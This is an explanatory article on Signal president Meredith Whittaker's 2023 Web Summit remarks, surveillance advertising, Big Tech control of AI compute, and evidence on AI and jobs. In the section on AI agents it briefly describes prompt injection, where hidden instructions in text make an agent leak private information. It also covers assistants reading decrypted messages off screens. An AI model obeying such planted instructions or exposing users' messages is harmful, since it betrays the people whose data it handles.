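# Meredith Whittaker on AI, Surveillance and Corporate Power at Web Summit 2023

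## What Whittaker said in Lisbon and how it was reported

Meredith Whittaker is a technology researcher and the president of Signal, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app. In November 2023 she spoke at Web Summit, a large annual technology conference in Lisbon. She criticised employers who use artificial intelligence as an excuse to worsen working conditions, and companies that make their money from personal data. In interviews that year she also argued that talk of AI ending humanity distracts from the harm AI already does, and that this suits the companies selling AI.

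Much of her criticism concerns what she calls the *surveillance business model*, in which a company earns money by collecting data about people and using it to target advertising or sell predictions. Signal, by contrast, cannot read its users' messages because it uses *end-to-end encryption*, which only the sender and recipient can undo. *Existential risk*, a term from the wider debate about AI, means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

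### From Google to Signal

Whittaker began in the industry in 2006, when people "valorised" and "fetishised" technology, as she told Boyle (2022) in *Surveillance 'existential' danger of tech*, an interview for the news agency AFP. She spent more than a decade at Google. According to *Meredith Whittaker*, a profile by the US privacy organisation EPIC, she led product and engineering teams there, founded the company's Open Research Group and co-founded M-Lab, a worldwide network that measures internet performance and publishes the results as open data. In 2017 she set up the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI.

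A year later she helped organise a mass walkout of Google staff. Boyle says the walkout was over working conditions. The Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk 'broke the seal' on global tech lay-offs*, an interview with Whittaker after her Lisbon appearance, says more specifically that staff objected to how Google had handled claims of sexual harassment. The biography on the Internet Governance Forum's *Ms. Meredith Whittaker* page also lists her among the core organisers of staff who found Google's response to concerns about AI insufficient. She was later a research professor at New York University and an AI adviser to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that enforces competition and consumer-protection law. She became Signal's president in September 2022.

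Whittaker knows a large technology company from the inside, and she now competes with another. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also owns Signal's rival WhatsApp, so when she attacks how Meta makes money, she is attacking a competitor. In 2022 she told Boyle that WhatsApp had around 1,000 engineers and many thousands of support staff, compared with 40 people at Signal. A year later, the Irish Examiner reported that Signal had about 50 employees and 40 million active users and needed some $50 million a year. Donations and loans fund Signal, including a $50 million loan from Brian Acton, who sold WhatsApp to Facebook in 2014. Although the two services compete, WhatsApp uses the encryption protocol that Signal developed.

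### The conference and the boycott

Web Summit 2023 ran from 13 to 16 November at the Altice Arena, according to the European Commission's event listing (2023). The organisers' roundup, Taylor's *Here's what you missed at Web Summit 2023*, reports 70,236 attendees from 153 countries, 2,608 start-ups, 906 investors and more than 2,100 members of the media. Attendance was close to the previous year's 71,033 (Invezz, *Daily highlights and impressions of Web Summit 2022*, 2022), but the number of investors fell by about 16%, from 1,081 in 2022 (The Irish Times, *Web Summit faces acid test with Lisbon event*, 2023).

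On 13 October, a month before Web Summit opened, its co-founder and chief executive, Paddy Cosgrave, criticised Western support for Israel following the Hamas attacks. "War crimes are war crimes even when committed by allies," he wrote on social media. Bergen (2023), in *Google and Meta join growing list of companies*, describes what followed. A group of Israeli investors called for a boycott, and venture capitalists in Israel, the US and Europe pulled out. Intel and Siemens withdrew on 19 October, and Google, Meta and the payments company Stripe confirmed the next day that they would not attend. Amazon's cloud division also withdrew. Cosgrave apologised and resigned before the end of the month, but remained the majority owner.

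Meta had not sponsored the conference, but its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, had been due to speak. With Clegg no longer speaking and Google absent, the companies with most reason to answer Whittaker's criticism of the industry had nobody on the programme. Some large firms still sent speakers, including Microsoft, whose chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, gave a talk on AI and the climate, and Alibaba, whose president, Kuo Zhang, spoke on the main stage on the same day as Whittaker.

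Cosgrave's successor was Katherine Maher, a former head of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. The Irish Times' *Web Summit aims to host debates not be their subject* reported that on the opening night she defended everyone's right to express a view on the war, but added that "considering the weight of your words" was a different matter. Maher also chaired the board of the Signal Foundation, which gave her a supervisory role over Whittaker, one of the conference's main speakers. The Irish Examiner mentioned this connection, but three Irish Times articles on the event did not. There is no sign that Whittaker owed her place to it. She had already spoken at Web Summit in Lisbon in 2022 and at its Brazilian offshoot in Rio de Janeiro in May 2023, both while Cosgrave was in charge. But the connection is relevant to the longest write-ups of her talk, which come from Web Summit's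 own staff.

### Her appearances

Whittaker's main appearance was on Tuesday 14 November, the first full day of the conference. *8 of the most anticipated talks at Web Summit 2023*, a preview by MaeveH (2023) on Web Summit's site, listed it under the heading "Is AI the real deal or all hype?" and said that she would discuss "the truth about its effect on humanity". The Irish Times' *AI the focus on first full day of Web Summit* places her on the main stage that day. It also mentions a main-stage discussion of the real value of AI versus the hype, but doesn't name the speakers. This was very probably her session, although the preview's heading may not have been its official title.

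Web Summit also advertised a question-and-answer session with her for the first day. None of the press reports describes it or mentions a press conference. The reporters who quote her seldom name the session, so there is some doubt about where she made particular remarks.

Most of what survives of Whittaker's remarks on AI and work comes from Taylor. Whittaker said that AI was giving employers "a pretext to degrade the working conditions" of the people who manage the AI systems, more than it was replacing anyone. Her examples were Uber and the wider gig economy, in which people take on work job by job, usually through an app. She said politicians and the public were "distracted by the shiny promises of tech" while employment status declined around the world. She warned the audience against claims that AI is "a magical technology that replaces workers", because those claims had not come true.

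The Irish Examiner covered Whittaker's criticism of data collection in its conference report, *Web Summit speaker hit out at Big Tech 'surveillance business model'*, which singled out her attack on Meta. In the later interview she called the surveillance business model "incredibly profitable" for Signal's rivals and said that offering the same service without collecting data was "extremely expensive". A private messenger has to match the features of the large ones, including calls and file sharing, without the income they get from data.

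Whittaker also told the conference that "one jurisdiction can do a lot to shape technology", even if it is not the United States, because technology companies operate almost everywhere. She thought regulation would work best if Europe, the US and others drew up rules together. Regulation was a topical issue in Dublin that week because Ireland's data protection commissioner, Helen Dixon, had just confirmed that she would leave her post. Whittaker said she did not know the commission's methods well, but she hoped the next commissioner would "undermine the surveillance business model" and push back on the advertising that pays for it.

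The rest of the interview covered the year's tech lay-offs, unions and the conference itself. She declined to comment in full on Cosgrave's resignation. Asked how the event compared with the year before, she said attendance did not seem to have fallen and there was "maybe less food in the speakers forum".

### What the coverage left out

Accounts of her visit differed considerably between outlets. Taylor's roundup includes the argument about work but nothing from her on advertising, personal data or Meta. The Irish Examiner interview covers data, regulation and lay-offs but does not mention AI. The Irish Times named her as one of the day's leading speakers but did not quote her. On AI and work, it quoted Manny Medina, chief executive of the software company Outreach, who thought AI could make things more equal for workers.

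Other outlets gave her less coverage. Context's *Web Summit* (2023), a summary of the week from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's newsroom, draws on the data scientist Cassie Kozyrkov and the whistleblower Chelsea Manning in its passage on AI and does not mention Whittaker there. TechRadar's *2023 Lisbon Web Summit* listed her among the big names and called her the Signal Foundation's chief executive. The Irish Times had called her its chair, which was Maher's position. Most of the press focused on the boycott, which had already framed Davies's (2023) preview for Euronews, *AI, start-ups and sustainability*.

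Even where a reporter quoted her, the exact words are uncertain. In Taylor's roundup, Whittaker responds to the fear that machines will replace people by saying that "we can't talk about AI as an agency". Taylor's second post on the talk, *The problem isn't AI; it's us*, has the same passage except that the phrase is "as having agency". Both versions continue, "AI isn't doing this."

The second wording makes better sense. An agency is an organisation, whereas having agency means being able to act independently, and her point was that employers make these decisions and should answer for them. She said something similar the following spring in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*: "we cannot talk about technology as an independent agent" outside human decisions and accountability. Her meaning is therefore fairly clear, but the slip suggests that nobody checked the quotations against a recording.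 The second post has other signs of haste, such as "large learning models" for large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The reports are not reliable enough to support an argument that depends on her exact words in Lisbon.

No recording or transcript of the talk appears to be public, and the reports do not name a moderator. Taylor's direct quotations from Whittaker total just under 70 words, about half a minute of speech. The reports leave out any evidence she offered about Uber, any qualifications she made and any questions she took, and they do not mention anyone on stage challenging her. Taylor's second post pairs her remarks with those of Albert Wenger, an investor at Union Square Ventures, who argued at the same conference that AI could free people from unnecessary labour and called for a universal basic income. But Taylor does not present his argument as a reply to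 Whittaker, and the two may never have shared a stage.

None of these accounts mentions Whittaker discussing existential risk in Lisbon in 2023. Her claim that the subject distracts from present harms comes from other interviews, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to this talk without a recording to confirm it.

### Remarks from other events

The mistake is easy to make because coverage of Whittaker at Web Summit a year earlier did use the word "existential", though in another sense. In November 2022 she opened the main stage with a talk on privacy and the surveillance economy. Invezz summarised her as saying that surveillance was the greatest existential threat facing technology. In the same week she told Boyle that people were turning to Signal because they saw the "real existential dangers" of handing their thoughts, locations and networks of friends to companies and states. AFP's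 story was published around the world; The Star's *Surveillance ‘existential’ danger of tech, says Signal boss* (2022) carried it in Malaysia two days later. In Boyle's account, she was talking about what surveillance can do to the people under it, not about human extinction or AI.

Whittaker made her best-known remark about ChatGPT in Rio. Taylor's *Making tech better* reports that when someone gave her an example of the chatbot producing false information, she called it "a bullshit engine" and asked why anyone would use one for anything serious. She compared the demonstration version that Microsoft had released to an uncle who has a few drinks at a family gathering and then talks confidently about things he knows nothing about. She objected to putting such a system into a search engine, where people look for facts they do not already know and so cannot easily spot an error. Her Lisbon remarks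 on work do not depend on this complaint about reliability, since an employer can use an accurate system as a pretext just as well as a faulty one. A podcast interview from the same trip, Nash Squared's *Are provisions surrounding privacy in the Online Safety Bill 'magical' thinking?*, was about privacy and the British bill.

In June 2023 she also discussed AI ethics at the Bloomberg Technology Summit, where she linked AI and surveillance, which the Lisbon coverage treats separately. "AI is a surveillance technology," she said, as quoted in HOLO's *Venn Diagram of AI Concerns and Privacy Concerns a Circle* (2023). On this view, worries about AI and about privacy were the same. She added that most people are "subjects" of AI rather than users, because other people apply it to them, often out of sight, when deciding what resources they can have.

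## How collecting personal data is said to concentrate AI in a few companies

Whittaker's account of AI begins with advertising. In *Meredith Whittaker’s speech on winning the Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024), she said that the Clinton administration put "NO restrictions on commercial surveillance" in the 1990s, although its own agencies had warned it about data collection. Advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to buy, so companies that sold advertising had a strong incentive to learn what they could about their users. The income paid for data centres, and the free services that gathered the data let these companies reach billions of people directly.

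Large AI models need data, money, a way to reach customers, and *compute*, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run them. In another copy of the speech, *Meredith Whittaker, Winner of 2024 Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024), she concludes that "it's the data and the compute" that decide who wins. Only a few firms in the US and China could therefore build such models from start to finish, and everyone else was "licensing infrastructure".

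She also argued that AI creates more of the data it depends on. At a conference in September 2023, she said that AI "requires the surveillance business model" and was a way to "entrench and expand" it (Coldewey, 2023, *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker*). A longer extract, *AI = surveillance*, includes her example of a facial recognition camera with emotion-reading software, which she called pseudo-scientific. The camera adds a record about whoever walks past, and an employer or a police force can act on that record even if it is wrong. In May 2024 she told AFP that incorrect output still "has power to classify, order and direct our lives" (The Star, *AI relies on mass surveillance, warns Signal boss*). Her remark that most people are "subjects" of AI is part of this argument.

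The Lisbon reports include only the commercial part of the argument, that the surveillance business model is very profitable and competing without it is expensive. The full argument is that a few companies now control AI and that surveillance gave them this control. There is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

### Who controls the computing power

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker had founded, argued in a report that "there is no AI without Big Tech". It called AI start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because they rented servers from the large companies and competed to be bought by them. Server hardware was so scarce that Microsoft rationed it among some of its own AI teams. Microsoft had also threatened to restrict access to Bing search data for customers developing possible rivals to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

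Whittaker made the same case with the institute's directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, three weeks after Web Summit. Their article in MIT Technology Review, *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech* (5 December 2023), argued that nearly every start-up and research lab depended on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for the computers to train its models and for access to customers. They had a recent example in OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, the day after Web Summit ended. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman and his staff, and he was back in charge within five days. The Nation's *Silicon Landlords* also took up the argument that December.

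Later figures support their point about computing power. The Irish Times' *Rapid growth of AI poses ‘profound’ threat to privacy*, a report on Whittaker's appearance at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, linked to a story that said large technology companies planned to spend over $300 billion on AI that year. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held a little over 60% of the world market for rented cloud computing in 2025. That market includes much besides AI, but few other companies can supply computers on the scale that a leading AI lab needs.

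*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and the deals Amazon and Google each made with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In return for their investments, the cloud companies received shares or rights to revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The labs had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services. Some cloud companies also gained access to sensitive technical and business information. Commission staff warned that the deals could make it harder for labs to switch supplier and for other developers to get compute. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

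This dependence falls short of ownership. Whittaker said that OpenAI was "effectively part of Microsoft" and Anthropic "effectively part of Google" in Schweizer Monat's undated interview *When AI systems are used, they are usually used for surveillance*, probably from 2023. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights, according to court documents reported in March 2025. OpenAI has also signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon, which lets it bargain between suppliers, though all of them are very large companies.

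The claim about access to customers has held up less well. In September 2023 ChatGPT was losing users, according to web traffic figures in AI Now Institute's *How Big Tech is co-opting the rising stars of artificial intelligence*, and Google was building its own chatbot into Gmail and Google Docs. "Ownership of the ecosystem matters," Myers West said. Owning an ecosystem clearly helps, but OpenAI started without a search engine, phone or social network, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users. The field is still concentrated, but OpenAI has joined the companies at the top.

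### Whether surveillance is the cause

Google and Meta have used AI to target advertising and have invested heavily in developing the technology further. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the fight to reclaim AI from Big Tech's control*, published in 2021, put the previous year's advertising revenue at over $140 billion for Google and $84 billion for Facebook, as Meta was then called. Their annual reports for 2024 showed advertising revenue of about $265 billion and $161 billion, respectively.

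The same explanation does not fit Microsoft, which made its money mainly from software and cloud services, or Amazon, which made its money from retail and cloud services. Whittaker's answer, in Signal's *NDSS Keynote* (2024), was that technology companies either earn money from surveillance advertising or are "providing services and infrastructure to those that do". But cloud companies also serve hospitals, banks and Signal itself. If selling computing power to these customers counts as part of the surveillance business, the category covers nearly the whole industry and no longer explains why only some firms came to dominate AI.

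Myers West has offered an explanation based on the cost of very large models, which does not depend on surveillance. In AI Now Institute's *What if Tech Execs Don’t Really Need All These Data Centers*, which reproduces a New Republic article of December 2024, she said there were "many different ways of building AI", some of which use far less energy. The industry had settled on very large models while companies with cloud businesses dominated the labs, and those companies could afford the models more easily than smaller rivals could. If cost is the barrier, anyone with enough capital from any source could enter the field. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund.

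The role of data is also less direct than her argument suggests. AI Now's 2023 report said that firms with the most "behavioral data" would have an edge in consumer AI. This is convincing for advertising and recommendation systems, which learn from what people click and buy. But language models learn mainly from web pages, books and computer code, which a company can collect without running an advertising business. Whittaker told Schweizer Monat that large numbers of people had to label and assess the data, at great expense. That expense is a good reason to expect concentration, but it is again a financial barrier.

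Scraping the web still raises a privacy problem, since public text contains a great deal about identifiable people who never agreed to its use. One could reasonably call that surveillance, but it differs from the surveillance business model. OpenAI scraped the web without selling any advertising, and both OpenAI and Anthropic grew mainly by selling subscriptions and access to their models.

Advertising has since reached chatbots. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for US users on its free and cheapest plans, and said it would not sell their conversations to advertisers. Anthropic said the same month that it would keep Claude free of advertising. Whittaker's prediction that AI would extend the surveillance business model therefore looks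 right for Meta and plausible for OpenAI. But OpenAI reversed the order she describes, building its models first and turning to advertising later, when it had to pay for enormous amounts of compute.

### What open models change

Whittaker has argued since at least 2023 that control of AI by a few companies remains a concern even if anyone can download a powerful model. She makes the argument most fully in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which she published in Nature in November 2024 with David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West. They accept that openness can benefit people by letting them inspect, reuse and build on a system. But a company can release a model and keep back its training data, and downloading the model does not give anyone the labour or compute to make another. Large companies also created much of the software that developers use to build models,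 including Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow. When outsiders improve tools that work with a company's model, the company can use those improvements too.

The word "open" has caused some of the confusion. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, produced a definition for AI (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025). It requires a developer to provide the code, the parameters and information about the data, so that anyone can use, study, modify and share the system. Many models advertised as open don't meet this definition and are instead *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Whittaker complained to Schweizer Monat that Meta had called its LLaMA model open source while releasing very little information about it. Her stronger point is that even a system that fully met the definition would not include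 a data centre.

The range of developers has widened since then. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka reports that a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot led the open-weight field that December. The French company Mistral also releases strong open-weight models. In March 2024, just after Microsoft bought a small stake in Mistral, Kak called the company one of the "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", in a Financial Times remark that the AI Now Institute lists on its site. But in September 2025 ASML, a Dutch maker of chip machinery, became Mistral's largest shareholder. Kak's description fits Moonshot better, since the Chinese retail and cloud company Alibaba is one of its main investors.

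Open-weight models mainly loosen developers' control over how AI is used. A hospital or a small company can adapt one and run it on machines it owns or rents, without sending its questions to the developer. It can also change cloud providers and keep the same model. Widder, Whittaker and West's case is about who can train a competitive model from scratch, which, as they argued, remains beyond nearly everyone.

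### Signal as a counterexample

Whittaker runs Signal, a messaging service that tries to operate without collecting personal data. She told Schweizer Monat that Signal encrypts the content of messages and protects users' names, profiles, contact lists and group memberships. WhatsApp does not protect this surrounding information in the same way. Signal does know the phone number that a person registers with. In the responses to US court orders that it has published, it could provide only the times when an account was created and last connected. Signal also uses a small AI model that finds faces in photographs so that users can blur them. The model runs on the phone and sends nothing to Signal.

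On the last day of Web Summit 2023, Whittaker and her colleague Joshua Lund published *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive*, an account of what this costs. Infrastructure came to about $14 million a year and staff to about $19 million. The largest infrastructure expense was $6 million for the text messages and calls that verify new users' phone numbers. The $50 million a year that the Irish Examiner reported after the summit was a projection for 2025.

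These sums are small by the standards of AI. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the compute alone for training GPT-4 cost about $78 million, more than twice Signal's yearly spending in 2023. Signal is good evidence that a messenger with tens of millions of users can work without collecting their data, but much weaker evidence that a non-profit could build a leading AI model in the same way. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, turned to Microsoft for money.

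Signal also depends on the large companies. Acton could make his loan because Facebook had bought WhatsApp, so money from the surveillance business helped to fund Signal. It rents servers too, and it went down when Amazon's cloud service failed on 20 October 2025. Whittaker responded that a worldwide, real-time service had no realistic alternative to the few companies with infrastructure on that scale. The failure illustrates her point about concentration. It also shows that concentration is distinct from surveillance, since Amazon could interrupt Signal's messages but could not read them.

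Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal, is now trying something similar with AI. According to *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026), he runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. If it works as described, people can use AI without producing data for the company that provides it, and Whittaker's statement that "AI is a surveillance technology" is too broad. But Confer relies on open-weight models, so other organisations still had to gather the data and pay for the training.

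### AI agents and private messages

Since 2025 Whittaker has concentrated on a more immediate threat to Signal: *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks by themselves using a person's apps, files and accounts. End-to-end encryption protects a message between two devices, but the recipient's phone has to decrypt it to display it. An agent that can read the screen can therefore read the message without breaking the encryption, and may store it or send it to a company's server. One person's agent can also expose what everyone else in a conversation wrote.

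Her early example was Recall, a Microsoft feature that takes a picture of the computer screen every few seconds and stores the text for the user to search later. At the Paris summit she warned about what would happen if someone hacked a computer holding such a record. In May 2025 Signal began to block Recall on Windows with a setting meant for copyright protection, which makes the app's window appear blank in screenshots. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* acknowledged that this could interfere with screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired sight, but said Microsoft had given app developers no better tool.

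By November 2025 she was calling agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging, according to *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025). As in her 2022 interview with AFP, she was not referring to human extinction. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports that in January 2026 she told an audience at Davos that agents were "perilous" for secure apps. In an essay for The Economist, she accused the makers of operating systems of "hollowing out" Signal's ability to guarantee privacy, and by June she was describing Microsoft's Copilot agents as a backdoor. She has also warned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, for example to make it pass on private information.

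Signal acted again in November 2026, this time on phones. *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning* (Keverenge, 2026) suggests a reason: Google's Gemini could already order food and book rides through other companies' Android apps, and Apple's Siri AI could understand what was on an iPhone's screen. According to *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (Pogorelec, 2026), Signal prevents screenshots inside its iPhone app, which also stops Siri AI from reading it. On Android, Signal detects when an assistant tries to read the screen and then turns on its existing screen protection. Pogorelec tested the block by taking a screenshot, which showed Signal's logo on a white background.

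Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, written for the US digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, welcomed the change and noted that it is on by default. But an agent might still find Signal's content among the files on a device, and Signal cannot reliably block screenshots on Macs. Users can also turn the protection off to take screenshots, which exposes their contacts' messages as well as their own.

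Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* points out that a private conversation has always depended on the other person's discretion, and that AI amplifies the problem. Someone could always photograph a chat or show it to a friend. Now a person may also expose a conversation without deciding to, because an assistant came with the phone.

Apple's answer is to process data on the device or on servers designed so that Apple cannot see it. *The future of Siri*, a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, argues that this is not private enough. According to Pogorelec, Signal objects that the platform company still decides which guarantees to offer. Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give apps a documented way to keep AI away from their screens, files and notifications without breaking other functions.

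That request also weakens one version of Whittaker's argument. According to The Next Web, she holds that agents with near-total access are structurally incompatible with end-to-end encryption. But if an opt-out would solve most of the problem, the incompatibility comes from the access that operating systems grant, which their makers could change. The problem doesn't depend on advertising either, since Apple earns most of its money from selling devices, yet Signal has the same problem with Siri AI as with Gemini. The power here comes from owning the operating system, and Signal needs permission from three companies to keep its users' messages private.

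## Whether AI replaces workers or gives employers a pretext

Employers decide how to use AI at work, whichever company supplies it. The best-reported part of Whittaker's Lisbon talk was about that decision. She has argued that AI "often doesn't replace workers", because so many people have to build it, maintain it and correct its mistakes. Employers still use it as a pretext to cut workers' pay and status. Executives are responsible for this, because they decide whether to lay people off.

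The claim about replacement is incomplete, because a system may need thousands of people to label its data and still take a translator's job. The labellers can live in another country and earn far less than she did. The claim about executives is easier to defend, but it would be true even if AI did replace everyone in an office, since someone would still have chosen to buy it and dismiss the staff. We therefore can't use it to tell whether a given employer is replacing people or making excuses.

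### Hollywood writers and Uber drivers

Whittaker has used Hollywood to show how AI can give employers a pretext to pay less for workers they still need. A studio could have a chatbot produce a rough script and then hire a writer to fix it. The writer may do almost as much work as on a new script, but the studio can call the job a rewrite, which has a lower minimum rate. If the chatbot's draft counted as source material, as a novel does, the writer would be treated as having only adapted it, which could mean a lesser credit, a lower fee and weaker rights in any sequel.

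The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over this problem. Its members ratified a new agreement about five weeks before Web Summit. Under the agreement, AI cannot be a writer, and text it generates is neither literary material nor source material. A studio must tell writers if it gives them AI-generated text, and it cannot require them to use AI. Writers may use AI if the studio consents. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on existing scripts, and the guild reserved the right to object.

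The agreement therefore stopped studios from paying writers less to rewrite a chatbot's draft. It did much less to protect writers from being replaced, because studios can still use AI and do not have to commission as many scripts as before. It does support Whittaker's point about responsibility, because the writers won better terms by bargaining while the technology stayed the same.

In Lisbon, Whittaker used Uber and the wider gig economy as her examples. Uber's business is a case of *labour law arbitrage*, in which a company arranges work so that weaker rules apply and keeps the money this saves. If drivers are self-employed, Uber generally does not owe them a minimum wage or paid holiday, and they bear the cost of the car and of waiting for passengers. The app assigns trips, sets fares and can block drivers, so Uber can direct a very large workforce without calling itself an employer.

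Courts and legislators have disagreed about whether that is acceptable. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday, partly because Uber set the fares and penalised drivers who turned down too many trips. A few months earlier, Californian voters had approved a measure, which Uber helped to fund, that kept drivers self-employed. The EU gave its member states until 2 December 2026 to apply a directive that presumes employment where a platform controls the work and forbids platforms from dismissing people by automated decision alone.

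Drivers in London and Los Angeles used much the same app but had different rights, so the case is mainly about employment status. A minicab firm with a telephone and a human dispatcher could have made the same legal argument. Uber has also become an awkward example of AI not replacing workers, because its customers in Austin and Atlanta have been able to get driverless Waymo cars since 2025.

### Lay-offs and the case for a basic income

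In her interview with the Irish Examiner, Whittaker described technology companies using the economy, rather than AI, as a pretext for layoffs. The companies had cut more than 200,000 jobs worldwide, including over 3,000 in Ireland. She said that Twitter "broke the seal" and gave the rest of the industry permission to blame "a fairly ephemeral economic downturn" while it broke promises and cut teams it did not value. The headline attributes this to Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half its staff the following week, but Whittaker names only Twitter in the quotes.

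Whittaker said the lay-offs "simply prove the point that your employer is not your family". EU redundancy rules had protected many of the Irish workers. She wanted people elsewhere to form unions and win similar protection, especially in the US, with its "impoverished social safety net".

She was right that the US did not go into recession in 2023. Her account of Twitter's influence is less convincing, because Snap had cut a fifth of its staff in August 2022 and Stripe announced large lay-offs the day before Twitter did. Many technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which probably explains more of the cuts than Twitter's influence does.

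Albert Wenger, whose remarks Taylor set beside Whittaker's, was more hopeful about machines doing people's work. He argued that a society with such advanced technology should not be one where people "absolutely must work just to survive". With a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, they could afford to look after animals or restore nature. His position is compatible with Whittaker's, because a basic income large enough to live on would let workers refuse a worse contract and so make the pretext less effective. But a government would have to legislate for the payment and fund it, and if it were too small to live on, employers might treat it as a reason to pay less.

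### What employment records show

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing demand for some workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), the latest version of a study first released in August 2025. They used records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, divided them into five groups, and compared employment across the groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

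Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gives a shortfall of 15% a year earlier. The first version of the study gave 13%, using a different calculation. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

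The declines in employment came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people. Dismissals and resignations fell. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks outright, while employment held steady or grew where they used it to assist their own work. This looks more like replacement than Whittaker allowed, although the people affected were never hired and so do not appear in any count of lay-offs.

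The study found no matching change in base pay, which is evidence against the claim that employers are using AI to cut wages. But payroll records cover only employees. If a firm stopped hiring junior designers and bought the same work from freelancers, the records would show less hiring and unchanged pay, but not the loss of status Whittaker describes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results broadly hold when they allow for outsourcing, so outsourcing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

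They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the divergence between exposed and unexposed jobs began before ChatGPT, a point also made in the title of another paper, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). When they accounted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18% to 9%. This may mean that graduates are having a bad few years for reasons other than AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) suggests otherwise. In the quarter of occupations where exposure to AI had grown most, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% between early 2023 and early 2026, and the number of those without a bachelor's degree fell by about 15%.

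Danish evidence makes it harder to accept that AI is replacing workers. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect, including journalism, software development and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar people who did not use them, before and after ChatGPT appeared. The average effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and they ruled out average effects larger than 2%. An earlier version (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots saved users only 3% of their time on average.

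They also found that early-career employment fell in exposed Danish jobs, as in the US. But it fell no more at firms that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at firms that did not. If AI were replacing junior staff directly, the decline should have been steeper where people used it. The main weakness of this result is that the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do much useful work.

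The same study partly supports Whittaker's claim that AI needs people to look after it. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, and some of those tasks involved checking AI output. Their pay did not fall, however, so the Hollywood pattern had not spread to ordinary Danish offices.

Freelancers have fewer protections, and the evidence on them is closer to what Whittaker described. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of an online labour platform in the four months after ChatGPT's release. Writing jobs fell by 2%, but writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Lower rates would explain the difference, but so would fewer hours or smaller commissions. The report also describes other research in which demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

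### Lay-offs that employers blame on AI

By 2026 employers were citing AI as a reason for lay-offs much more often. The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. Employers blamed AI for 54,836 planned job cuts in 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). In the first eleven months of 2026 they blamed it for 142,393, or 21% of all planned cuts, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Yet the total, 692,510, was 41% lower than a year earlier (Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives the full breakdown by industry). US unemployment was 4% in November, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

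These figures record the reasons employers gave, and employers have a motive to blame AI. In a January 2026 report covered by Fortune (2026), Oxford Economics suspected that some firms were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". A company may impress investors by attributing layoffs to automation instead of admitting that it hired too many people. People call this *AI washing*. Employers blamed tariffs for fewer than 8,000 job cuts in 2025, and economists quoted in Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* found it hard to believe that AI had caused so many more.

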